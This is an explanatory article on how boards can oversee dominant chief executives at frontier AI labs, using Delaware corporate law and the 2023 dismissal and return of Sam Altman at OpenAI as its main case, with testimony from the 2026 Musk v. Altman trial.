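# Dominant chief executives at frontier AI labs and what their boards can do

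## Who is supposed to be in charge of an AI company?

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Founders run several of these companies, and critics, including former directors, have accused some of those founders of making decisions alone, withholding information from directors or resisting oversight. In the best-known clash, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days.

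Whether such conduct is a failure of governance or only a management style depends on who holds which powers. In a US company, the starting point for dividing those powers is ordinary corporate law, which applies to an AI lab much as it does to a bank or a car maker.

### From shareholders to staff

Shareholders own a company's shares and elect its directors, but they do not run the business. The directors act together as a board, which appoints the chief executive and other senior managers, known in law as officers. The officers hire the staff and make the daily decisions. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, as Anthropic notes in its account of corporate governance, so Delaware's statute is the usual reference. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of" its board, unless the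 statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The words "under the direction of" make a large company workable because they allow directors to leave the running of the business to officers and supervise them. Every state has an equivalent rule, according to the law-school teaching text at Open Casebook, so a company cannot avoid it by leaving Delaware.

Those who appoint directors and officers can usually also remove them. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the votes may remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason, although they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Officers serve on whatever terms the bylaws or the board set. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, counts hiring and firing executives among the board's ordinary business decisions. A chief executive's authority therefore comes from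 the board, which can legally withdraw it.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its stockholders. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and the Delaware guide adds that they should review management's information critically and "not accept it blindly". Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and not for personal gain, and making a real effort to see that the company and its senior managers obey the law. Under the business judgment rule, a court will leave a decision alone if directors without a conflict of interest made it carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly.

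Officers owe duties too. *Corporate Officers as Agents* (DeMott, 2017) treats them as the company's agents, who must follow the board's lawful instructions and share material information with it, whether or not they think it wise. A Delaware judge took the same view in a 2016 case about Yahoo. But Delaware's statute contains no such duty to inform (O'Hare, 2019), whereas the D.C. Code's *Standards of conduct for officers* does. Delaware's statute does fully protect directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. Directors' right to rely on the chief executive is therefore much clearer than their right to receive information from them, which is why O'Hare wants companies to write a duty to inform into their bylaws.

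### Non-profits and public benefit corporations

Some labs have changed the top of this chain. A non-profit has no shareholders to collect its profits or elect its board. Its charter may give votes to members, but if it has no voting members, the directors commonly choose their own successors. A non-profit that controls a business takes the role shareholders would otherwise have. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. Investors in such a business may put in a great deal of money without being able to vote out the people at the top.

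A public benefit corporation, by contrast, is a for-profit company with stockholders in the usual position. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its charter must name a specific public benefit, and its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The company must report to stockholders on its progress at least every two years.

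The balancing duty is weak, because directors satisfy it with any decision that is informed, free of conflicts and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no enforceable duty to the public that is meant to benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted lab worth $100 billion, they would need a $2 billion holding, but once the lab lists, a moderately rich individual could qualify.

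Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation, concedes that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone new. To address this, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, the right to elect a growing number of its directors and eventually a majority. Changing who can hire and fire directors gives stronger control over them than a purpose clause does.

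### Votes without ownership

Founders can instead shift control toward themselves with supervoting shares, which give them more voting power than their stake in the company's value would. Each of these shares most often carries ten votes, compared with one for an ordinary share.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 100 of them, or 10%, with ten votes each, and everyone else holds the other 900, with one vote each. The founder then has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%, which is enough to elect and remove the board. In general, a founder who holds a fraction *s* of the shares, with *k* votes each, has *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes, which is a majority when *s* exceeds 1 / (*k* + 1). That threshold is 9.1% of the shares at ten votes each and 4.8% at twenty, the ratio Lyft and Pinterest chose when they listed.

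This calculation assumes that the founder holds all the supervoting shares, but early investors often hold some too. If they own another 100 at ten votes each, the founder's share of the vote falls to 1,000 in 2,800, or 36%. Many charters, however, convert supervoting shares into ordinary ones when the holder sells them. As the early investors sell, the founder's share of the vote rises, reaching 53% once all 100 have been sold.

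Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers*, examined the charters of US companies with two or more classes of shares. In over 80% of them, the controller could sell down to less than a tenth of the equity and stay in control. They argue that this weakens the controller's incentives to run the company well. A manager with a small stake in an ordinary company has to worry about dismissal, and an owner with most of the shares bears most of the losses from their own mistakes. A founder with 10% of the shares and 53% of the votes doesn't have to worry about dismissal and bears only ten cents of each dollar lost. The Council of Institutional Investors, quoted in The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026), adds that such founders may become slow to see when a strategy needs to change. Defenders reply that a founder with an unusual plan needs protection from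 impatient shareholders.

In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) judge the research on whether unequal voting rights raise or lower a company's value to be inconclusive. They found that about 10% of companies listing in the United States in 2000 had unequal votes, compared with about 35% in 2025, and that most technology companies that listed between 2020 and 2025 had them. They found no sign that chief executives last longer under unequal votes. Among those who were in post at the listing and later left, the average stay was 3.95 years with unequal votes and 4.66 years without. This counts against the view that the shares exist to keep founders in their jobs, although a founder who steps down as chief executive can still keep the votes.

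A board can dismiss a founder as chief executive, but a founder whose supervoting shares make them the main shareholder can then replace the directors.

### Formal and informal control

The powers described so far are formal control, which is written into law, a charter or share rights. A chief executive with few votes may still get their way through informal control, because directors depend on them for information or because staff and investors would follow them if they left. Founder dominance, the ability of a founder to prevail against the board, can rest on either kind of control.

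*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how information affects who controls decisions. It distinguishes the right to decide from effective control, and one of its examples is a board and its management. In the model, the superior learns enough about the options to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks what she prefers. An uninformed one does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since her own guess would probably be worse. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a board understands a fifth of the matters before it and the chief executive understands nine-tenths, the chief executive effectively decides 72% of them, although the board could lawfully overrule every one.

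In this model, the superior loses control without anyone misbehaving. She even gains from this, because subordinates work harder on proposals that are likely to be approved. How much she loses depends on how far her aims differ from theirs, and she has even less control when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Directors in a fast-moving industry are familiar with both conditions.

Belief in a particular person is another source of informal control. In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) argue that some chief executives draw power from shareholders' shared belief that nobody else could produce the same returns. In *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the legal scholar Chen Wang puts Altman in this group with Musk, who held about 12.8% of Tesla, and Jensen Huang, who held about 3.5% of the chip maker Nvidia. This power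 is less durable than the votes attached to supervoting shares because, as Hamdani and Kastiel stress, it can disappear quickly once markets lose faith.

Delaware law recognises only some of this. Its rules on dealings between a company and its controlling stockholder cover a person who has a majority of the votes, who has the right to choose a majority of the board, or who has at least a third of the votes and enough managerial power to have equivalent control. A chief executive who meets none of these tests is not a controlling stockholder, however much influence they have. The one-third threshold is a rough measure even of voting power, because small investors often do not vote (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Shareholder Voting Power*, 2026). A large holder's share of the votes cast can therefore be well above its share of the votes available. If 60% of the other votes are cast, a holder of 30% casts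 about 42% of the total.

### What "dictatorial" can mean

Complaints about a domineering chief executive tend to run together four kinds of conduct that call for different responses.

Centralised decision-making is the mildest form of dominance and is often legitimate. In *Rainbow Mountain, Inc. v. Terry Begeman*, a 2019 Delaware Court of Chancery case, an opponent argued that a company's president could not hire a law firm without a board vote. The judge disagreed because the bylaws let the president act at his own discretion unless the board had expressly limited him, and it had not. A founder who personally decides what to build and whom to hire may exhaust colleagues and make wrong decisions without taking any of the board's authority.

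Whether a chief executive has exceeded their delegated authority depends on law, not temperament. Officers' inherent powers generally cover the usual and ordinary course of business, and anything beyond that needs a grant of authority that is either express or implied by past practice, according to the law firm Morris James, writing on *Roccia v. Mugica* (2021). At a frontier lab, it can be hard to say what counts as ordinary. A computing contract worth billions of dollars, or the release of a much more capable model, might be routine for the company but have major consequences for everyone else. Unless the board has listed such decisions as reserved matters, which require its approval, a chief executive can plausibly claim the authority to make them.

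Withholding or misstating information is serious because it undermines decisions that the directors believe they are making freely. A chief executive can stay within their authority on every matter and still mislead the directors about what they are approving. The useful evidence is what the chief executive knew, what they told the board, and when. Forgetting to mention something is different from concealing it, and directors who never asked have a weaker complaint than directors who received a false answer.

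Retaliation means punishing people for objecting or for going to the board, by dismissing them, demoting them or taking away their shares. It also discourages the next employee with a worry from speaking up. It is hard to prove, since a chief executive may lawfully dismiss people for many other reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware’s Reversal of CEO Action Shows Risks of Legal Confusion* describes a founder who dismissed two dissenting co-founders after a dispute over how to divide the equity. The company then bought back their shares at $19.50 each, and a Delaware court undid the transactions. Bloomberg Government drew a lesson about formalities, that the board has to approve such steps before anyone acts. When a critic is dismissed without a required board vote, the missing vote is usually easier to prove than the retaliation.

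### When a board is cut off

A board may hold every formal power described above and still be unable to use it. A board is cut off when management bypasses it, which shows in three ways. First, the board learns of important decisions late, often after they have taken effect. Second, it hears about the company only from the chief executive or from people the chief executive has chosen and briefed. Third, its own decisions do not change what happens.

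Some dependence on management is normal and doesn't by itself show that a board has been cut off. According to O'Hare, directors of listed companies get most of their information from a package that officers prepare before each meeting. Mondaq's *How Independent Are Independent Directors?* reports that the scholars Kastiel and Nili call the result "informational capture", in which even directors with no ties to management lack the time and knowledge to check what it supplies. *Board Overload* (2026), a law article that draws on meeting data and interviews with directors, found that boards' responsibilities have grown dramatically while their size and number of meetings have barely changed. An overloaded board is at a disadvantage, but it can still call the head of finance or the head of safety and get a straight answer. If it can't, or if the answer comes back through the chief executive's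 office, the board is closer to being cut off.

The third sign distinguishes a board that lacks information from one that lacks power. *Gantler v. Stephens*, a Delaware Supreme Court case that DeMott recounts, involved both. According to the plaintiffs, a bank's board decided to explore a sale and told its managers to supply documents to two potential buyers. The managers, who preferred another plan, promised one bidder the documents but never sent them, so the board's lawful order had no effect. The board learned of this only after the bidder had withdrawn. But the court also held that the allegations, if true, showed disloyalty by most of the directors, who stood to gain from the managers' plan and later voted for it.

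## What was Sam Altman accused of at OpenAI?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that its board had dismissed Sam Altman after finding that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had hindered their ability to carry out their responsibilities and that they no longer had confidence in him.

Four directors made the decision. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders. The other three were independent of management: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. The directors published no examples. Altman testified that they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why, according to courtroom notes by Lopatto and Field (2026)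 in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

Most of the examples came out through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit Musk first filed in February 2024. He accused OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the non-profit mission he had helped to fund. To challenge Altman's honesty, Musk's lawyers questioned former directors and executives at length about the events of 2023. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes long extracts from their sworn depositions, and more testimony followed at a three-week trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

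Sworn testimony deserves more weight than anonymous briefing, but almost every witness had a personal interest. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned. Sutskever and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, have since founded their own AI companies. Shivon Zilis, another former director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman was defending his job. Sutskever also has a reason to protect OpenAI, because he put his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and testimony that damages the company could cost him money.

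Altman said in court on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He spoke of "misunderstandings", called himself honest and trustworthy, and said he had not known of some of the specific accusations. He mainly denied intent, which leaves open whether the directors lacked information they should have had. On several points, that is easier to establish than why they lacked it.

### Sutskever's memo

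In 2023 Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. In sworn testimony in October 2025, partly reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he explained how he came to write the memo. He later confirmed the accusation at trial, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported.

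By his account, Sutskever had been discussing his concerns with the independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He put the memo together and sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He had considered this for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

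So Sutskever already favoured dismissing Altman when he wrote the memo, which argued for it. In the deposition, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him where the material came from. Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. So did a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had attributed the claim to another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. The memo suggested that the directors might want to talk to certain employees. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed this up, and he said "It didn't occur to me" to approach the people Eddy named himself.

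When Eddy asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, Sutskever replied that such knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced.

Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of at least one episode. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Much of the rest of the memo passed on what Murati had told or shown him, so it adds little to her own testimony.

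### Statements about safety review

Murati's most serious accusation concerns OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need its review. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No," according to The Verge (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and she sent the model to the safety board anyway. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, according to the depositions.

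If Murati is right, Altman misstated a fact about a safeguard to an executive, though not directly to the directors. Sutskever and McCauley repeated the accusation, but Sutskever got it from Murati, and McCauley testified that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". Murati is therefore the only direct witness, and written messages from the time support her account.

This is fairly good evidence that Altman made the statement and that it was wrong, but weaker evidence that he lied, since Murati could not know what he believed and he may have misunderstood his lawyers. Kwon was the obvious person to ask, but Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he later realised he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review.

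McCauley confirmed two related incidents when a lawyer asked her about them as reasons for the dismissal. In one, Altman had said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. In the other, he had failed to disclose that GPT-4 was tested in India without review by the joint safety board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists the India release among the warning signs that led to the dismissal.

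Both complaints are about withholding or misstating information. The India test also comes closest to a breach of delegated authority, because skipping a compulsory review is more than a failure to report. But McCauley's complaint was that Altman did not disclose the test, and she did not say he had ordered it. On these points she simply answered "yes" to a lawyer's wording, so her answers are good evidence of what influenced her vote but add little about what happened.

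### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company.

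Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that she and the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. That cannot be literally true, since Altman sat on the board, but her testimony supports Toner's account. McCauley also named the failure to inform the board as a reason for the dismissal. This is the best corroborated of the allegations because three former directors agree on it. Zilis had left the board before the vote to dismiss Altman, so she had no decision of her own to justify, and she sent him a message of support after the vote.

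The directors reportedly objected that nobody had told them about the launch, not that Altman lacked the power to proceed with it. Even so, directors who learn of a major product from social media get information late and by accident.

Another problem was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies and received money, engineering expertise and staff time from OpenAI. Toner said in her deposition that people at a dinner had asked D'Angelo about possible conflicts of interest between the fund and OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board and perhaps some executives to ask how the fund worked, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman, as Toner understood it, owned it. This mattered to them because he was supposedly an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

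Altman testified in response to this accusation that he had never received any money from the fund. He had temporarily been its general partner, the party that controls an investment fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity. Giving the role to anyone with equity, he said, would have had adverse tax consequences.

Both sides therefore agree that Altman formally headed the fund, but they disagree about whether this gave him a financial interest. His tax explanation, if correct, makes self-enrichment less likely, but it does not explain why directors had to learn of his role from an email exchange that began with questions over dinner. The failure to disclose the role belongs with the accusations that he withheld information. This accusation rests mainly on Toner's testimony, which the emails she described could confirm or correct.

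Directors also worried about Altman's other investments. He and Brockman had both invested in Helion, a fusion-power company. Zilis said a possible deal with Helion "felt super out of left field" because the company had no official product. Altman, Helion's largest individual investor, said in his deposition that OpenAI had not yet done business with Helion but intended to if the technology worked.

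Documents at the trial showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI, according to Seetharaman (2026). Altman replied that he generally stepped aside from decisions where he might have a conflict. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after the dismissal, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts and had sent a note setting them out. A disclosed conflict can still distort a decision, but that is a different complaint from concealment. Taylor could testify only about Altman's conduct after the dismissal, not about what Altman had told the earlier directors.

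### Disputes over board seats

Several allegations concern attempts to influence who sat on the board. The most detailed is Toner's account of an effort to remove D'Angelo in April 2023. D'Angelo had become a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Altman then emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Poe, a product of his company Quora, used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that a conflict was too large if a director was closely involved with a company training advanced models that would compete with OpenAI's, and Quora was not training any.

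When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave another reason, which was that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was making communication difficult inside the company. Toner urged Altman to discuss this with D'Angelo first, and Altman agreed. She said she later learned that Altman had either never talked to D'Angelo about it or had not tried to solve the problem when he did. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had been overseeing them more closely.

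Toner saw this as attempted retaliation against a director. The proposal was in writing, and the change of reasons lends her view some support, but she inferred the motive. Altman also put the proposal to the whole board, where other directors could question it, and D'Angelo kept his seat.

In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and, at least at one point, supported removing her. Altman therefore had an arguable reason for wanting her gone. McCauley accused him of misrepresenting her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. Lobbying for a colleague's removal is ordinary boardroom politics, but inventing another director's support for it would be a misstatement meant to sway a board decision. McCauley can testify to what she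 did or did not say, but establishing what Altman claimed she had said would require testimony from the person who heard it, or a message.

The directors were also deadlocked over new members. They had discussed several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience. Toner agreed that Altman had been dragging his feet and had contributed significantly to the deadlock. McCauley said the failure to add independent members and a safety specialist had made the directors' concerns worse. Two witnesses thus support the account, but the conduct is hard to call improper, because Altman was a director and could oppose candidates he disliked. The concern is that a chief executive gains when the board that supervises him stays small and divided.

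Toner also said that Altman wanted to contribute several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to politician Will Hurd's campaign, while still expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told him this seemed very inappropriate, and he did not go ahead. The episode does not quite fit any of the four kinds of conduct. A large gift could have compromised a future director's independence, but Altman raised the idea with the board and accepted its objection. Toner saw even the proposal as "a sign of total disregard for the board's independence".

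### Complaints from inside management

Murati had given Altman her complaints in writing more than a year before the dismissal. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022, in which she wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals "generates chaos and churn". She added that the company talked about focus but kept changing priorities and moving people around under pressure. She asked Altman to use official channels when he wanted changes and to bring his concerns directly to her, because hearing them from others undermined the company's leadership.

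The document is valuable because Murati wrote it for Altman alone, long before anyone needed evidence for a dismissal or a trial. It supports the complaint that his management was centralised and erratic, which is the mildest of the four kinds of accusation. It is much less useful as evidence of dishonesty, which was not its main subject.

She went further under oath, testifying that she was concerned Altman would tell one colleague one thing and another "completely the opposite". A lawyer asked whether she had found him honest by the autumn of 2023, and after a long pause she answered, "Not always." She also said he had undermined her and set executives against one another. Sutskever's first-hand account of conflicting statements concerns a different episode but supports her general point. McCauley said that Altman's deceptions had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI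 CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

These accounts describe misleading statements to senior staff. This matters because directors depend on those staff for a view of the company other than the chief executive's. Executives who distrust one another are less likely to share what they know or take a problem to the directors together.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified in Altman's favour, saying that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Murati called her criticism "completely management related" and said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. After the dismissal, she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and was the first to sign the employees' letter against them. Toner criticised Murati for not telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the decision to dismiss Altman. The two women's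 accounts of each other do not establish whether Altman was truthful, but Murati's conduct makes it harder to treat her complaints as a demand for his removal.

The accusation with the least support is that Altman retaliated directly against staff. Sutskever titled one section of his memo "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". In it, he discussed meetings between Murati and Altman that an employee, Diane Yoon, had attended, but he never spoke to her about them.

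*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner, one of the directors, told the court there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal but a pattern related to honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Such a pattern is stronger evidence when the incidents come from separate sources, because each then needs its own innocent explanation. If one person reported them all, that person's error or grudge could explain the whole pattern.

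Murati supplied much of the material on safety review and the treatment of executives, but the directors knew about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and the disputes over board seats from their own experience. The case is therefore hard to dismiss as Murati's alone, though the directors still failed to test her part of it.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board set up a special committee of two directors, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, to examine the dismissal. On 8 December 2023 the committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. In March 2024 the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his seat.

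According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the former board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the decision did not stem from concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

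Those last two conclusions are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even when nothing he has done requires it to. WilmerHale also judged that the November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". That confirms the directors' stated reason was their real one, but does not establish that Altman lacked candour. OpenAI's summary contains no findings on ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or any other individual allegation.

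The finding about safety seems at odds with McCauley's testimony, since three of the six incidents she confirmed involved safety review. Both can be true if the directors objected to what Altman told people about the reviews rather than to the safety of the models. A board can lose trust in a chief executive over a false report about a harmless product. But the distinction is narrow, because directors need reports they can trust to judge whether a product is safe.

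OpenAI did not publish a full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024), so outsiders cannot see which allegations WilmerHale tested or how it weighed them. Taylor told reporters the review found that the former board had acted in good faith. Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024). They said they had told the investigators the same thing.

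Former directors also questioned the review. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board. She recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor himself had mentioned his long connection with Altman as a concern. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either committee member's independence. Zilis told the court she was most troubled that the investigators had not told the public what really happened.

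In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). In an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow called the WilmerHale review pivotal and listed it among the story's new elements. He said the magazine had reported cases where people inside OpenAI felt that things had been "covered up or deliberately not documented". He did not name them there, and their impressions are weaker evidence than sworn testimony. A full published report would let readers check those impressions.

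### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury found after about two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A claimant who misses the legal deadline for suing, called the statute of limitations, loses even if the accusation is true. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

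The court therefore made no finding on whether Altman had misled his directors. A timely lawsuit might not have produced one either, because Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves when OpenAI moved towards profit. Musk's lawyers used the events of 2023 to attack Altman's credibility. While cross-examining him, they cited eight people, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called this "character assassination".

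Jurors could have believed all eight and still rejected Musk's case, because the promises at issue dated from years earlier. Savitt told The American Lawyer (2026) that only Musk testified that Altman and Brockman had made him false promises about OpenAI's structure in 2017 and 2018. Jurors could also have accepted Musk's account without deciding whether Altman told the board about ChatGPT or the Startup Fund.

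## Why did OpenAI's board take Altman back within five days?

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no shareholders could vote them out for it. Yet within five days, three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him agreed to leave the board, and Altman was set to return.

### From the vote to the settlement

On Thursday 16 November 2023 the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field. They told Murati that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare. They did not consult Microsoft, which had put about $13 billion into OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power. Murati told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents.

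At noon on Friday, California time, the directors told Altman he was fired, and they announced it immediately. They also announced that Brockman would no longer chair the board but would stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and so did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

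By Saturday some directors were talking to Altman again. Two months later, he said in Davos that he had not seriously thought about returning until they called him that morning (Fortune, 2024). Early that Saturday he texted Nadella that he was on a board call, which fits his account. That weekend the remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed this at trial, according to Reuters. He opposed the merger. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Meanwhile, Microsoft prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman.

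In a second statement on Sunday, the board defended the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that day, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

The employees' letter became public on Monday 20 November. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported that the signatories said they might join the new Microsoft subsidiary "imminently" unless every director resigned. They also said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI staff, and they wanted Altman and Brockman back. Early reports counted more than 500 signatures. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than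 700 later that day, out of roughly 770 employees, and the final number passed 750, or about 97% of the staff. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed.

Altman spent Tuesday negotiating the membership of a new board, while Shear talked to the directors. That night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo (quoted in Willison, 2023). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

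D'Angelo stayed on the board, so the staff did not get everything they had asked for. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman had to accept an investigation of the events. When Altman formally resumed his post a week later, he and Taylor told employees that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

### Why Sutskever and Murati changed sides

"I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," Sutskever wrote on 20 November, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft had offered to hire the whole staff, and most of them had threatened to leave. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he felt that "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", according to Hemmadi (2026). He called the step a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt, as Observer reported. He still thought that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal".

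He had also misjudged how the staff would react. In his deposition, he said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. He owned a large stake in OpenAI but testified that he had not been worried about losing it.

Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman had gone, and three of them could still outvote Sutskever after his reversal. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and without him the board had nobody inside the company to defend its decision. Early on Monday, Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". He asked whether it was for real this time, and she replied that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed.

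Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but her position is harder to determine. Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind", and called her "remarkably passive".

Murati's text messages fit that description badly. Field reports that she refused to put her name to the board's Sunday statement, told Altman she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", and rehired him while she was still interim chief executive. On Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to its rivals. She may well have been passive towards the directors, but by Sunday she was working hard for Altman's return. Her messages are consistent with her sworn claim that she had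 wanted him to stay, and also with Toner's suspicion that she chose the winning side, since by then most of the company visibly backed Altman.

### Loyalty, jobs and money

Some staff showed their loyalty to Altman before Microsoft made anyone an offer. Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on Friday. The first report that a planned sale of employees' shares was in danger came a day later, although people who owned shares could already have guessed that it was.

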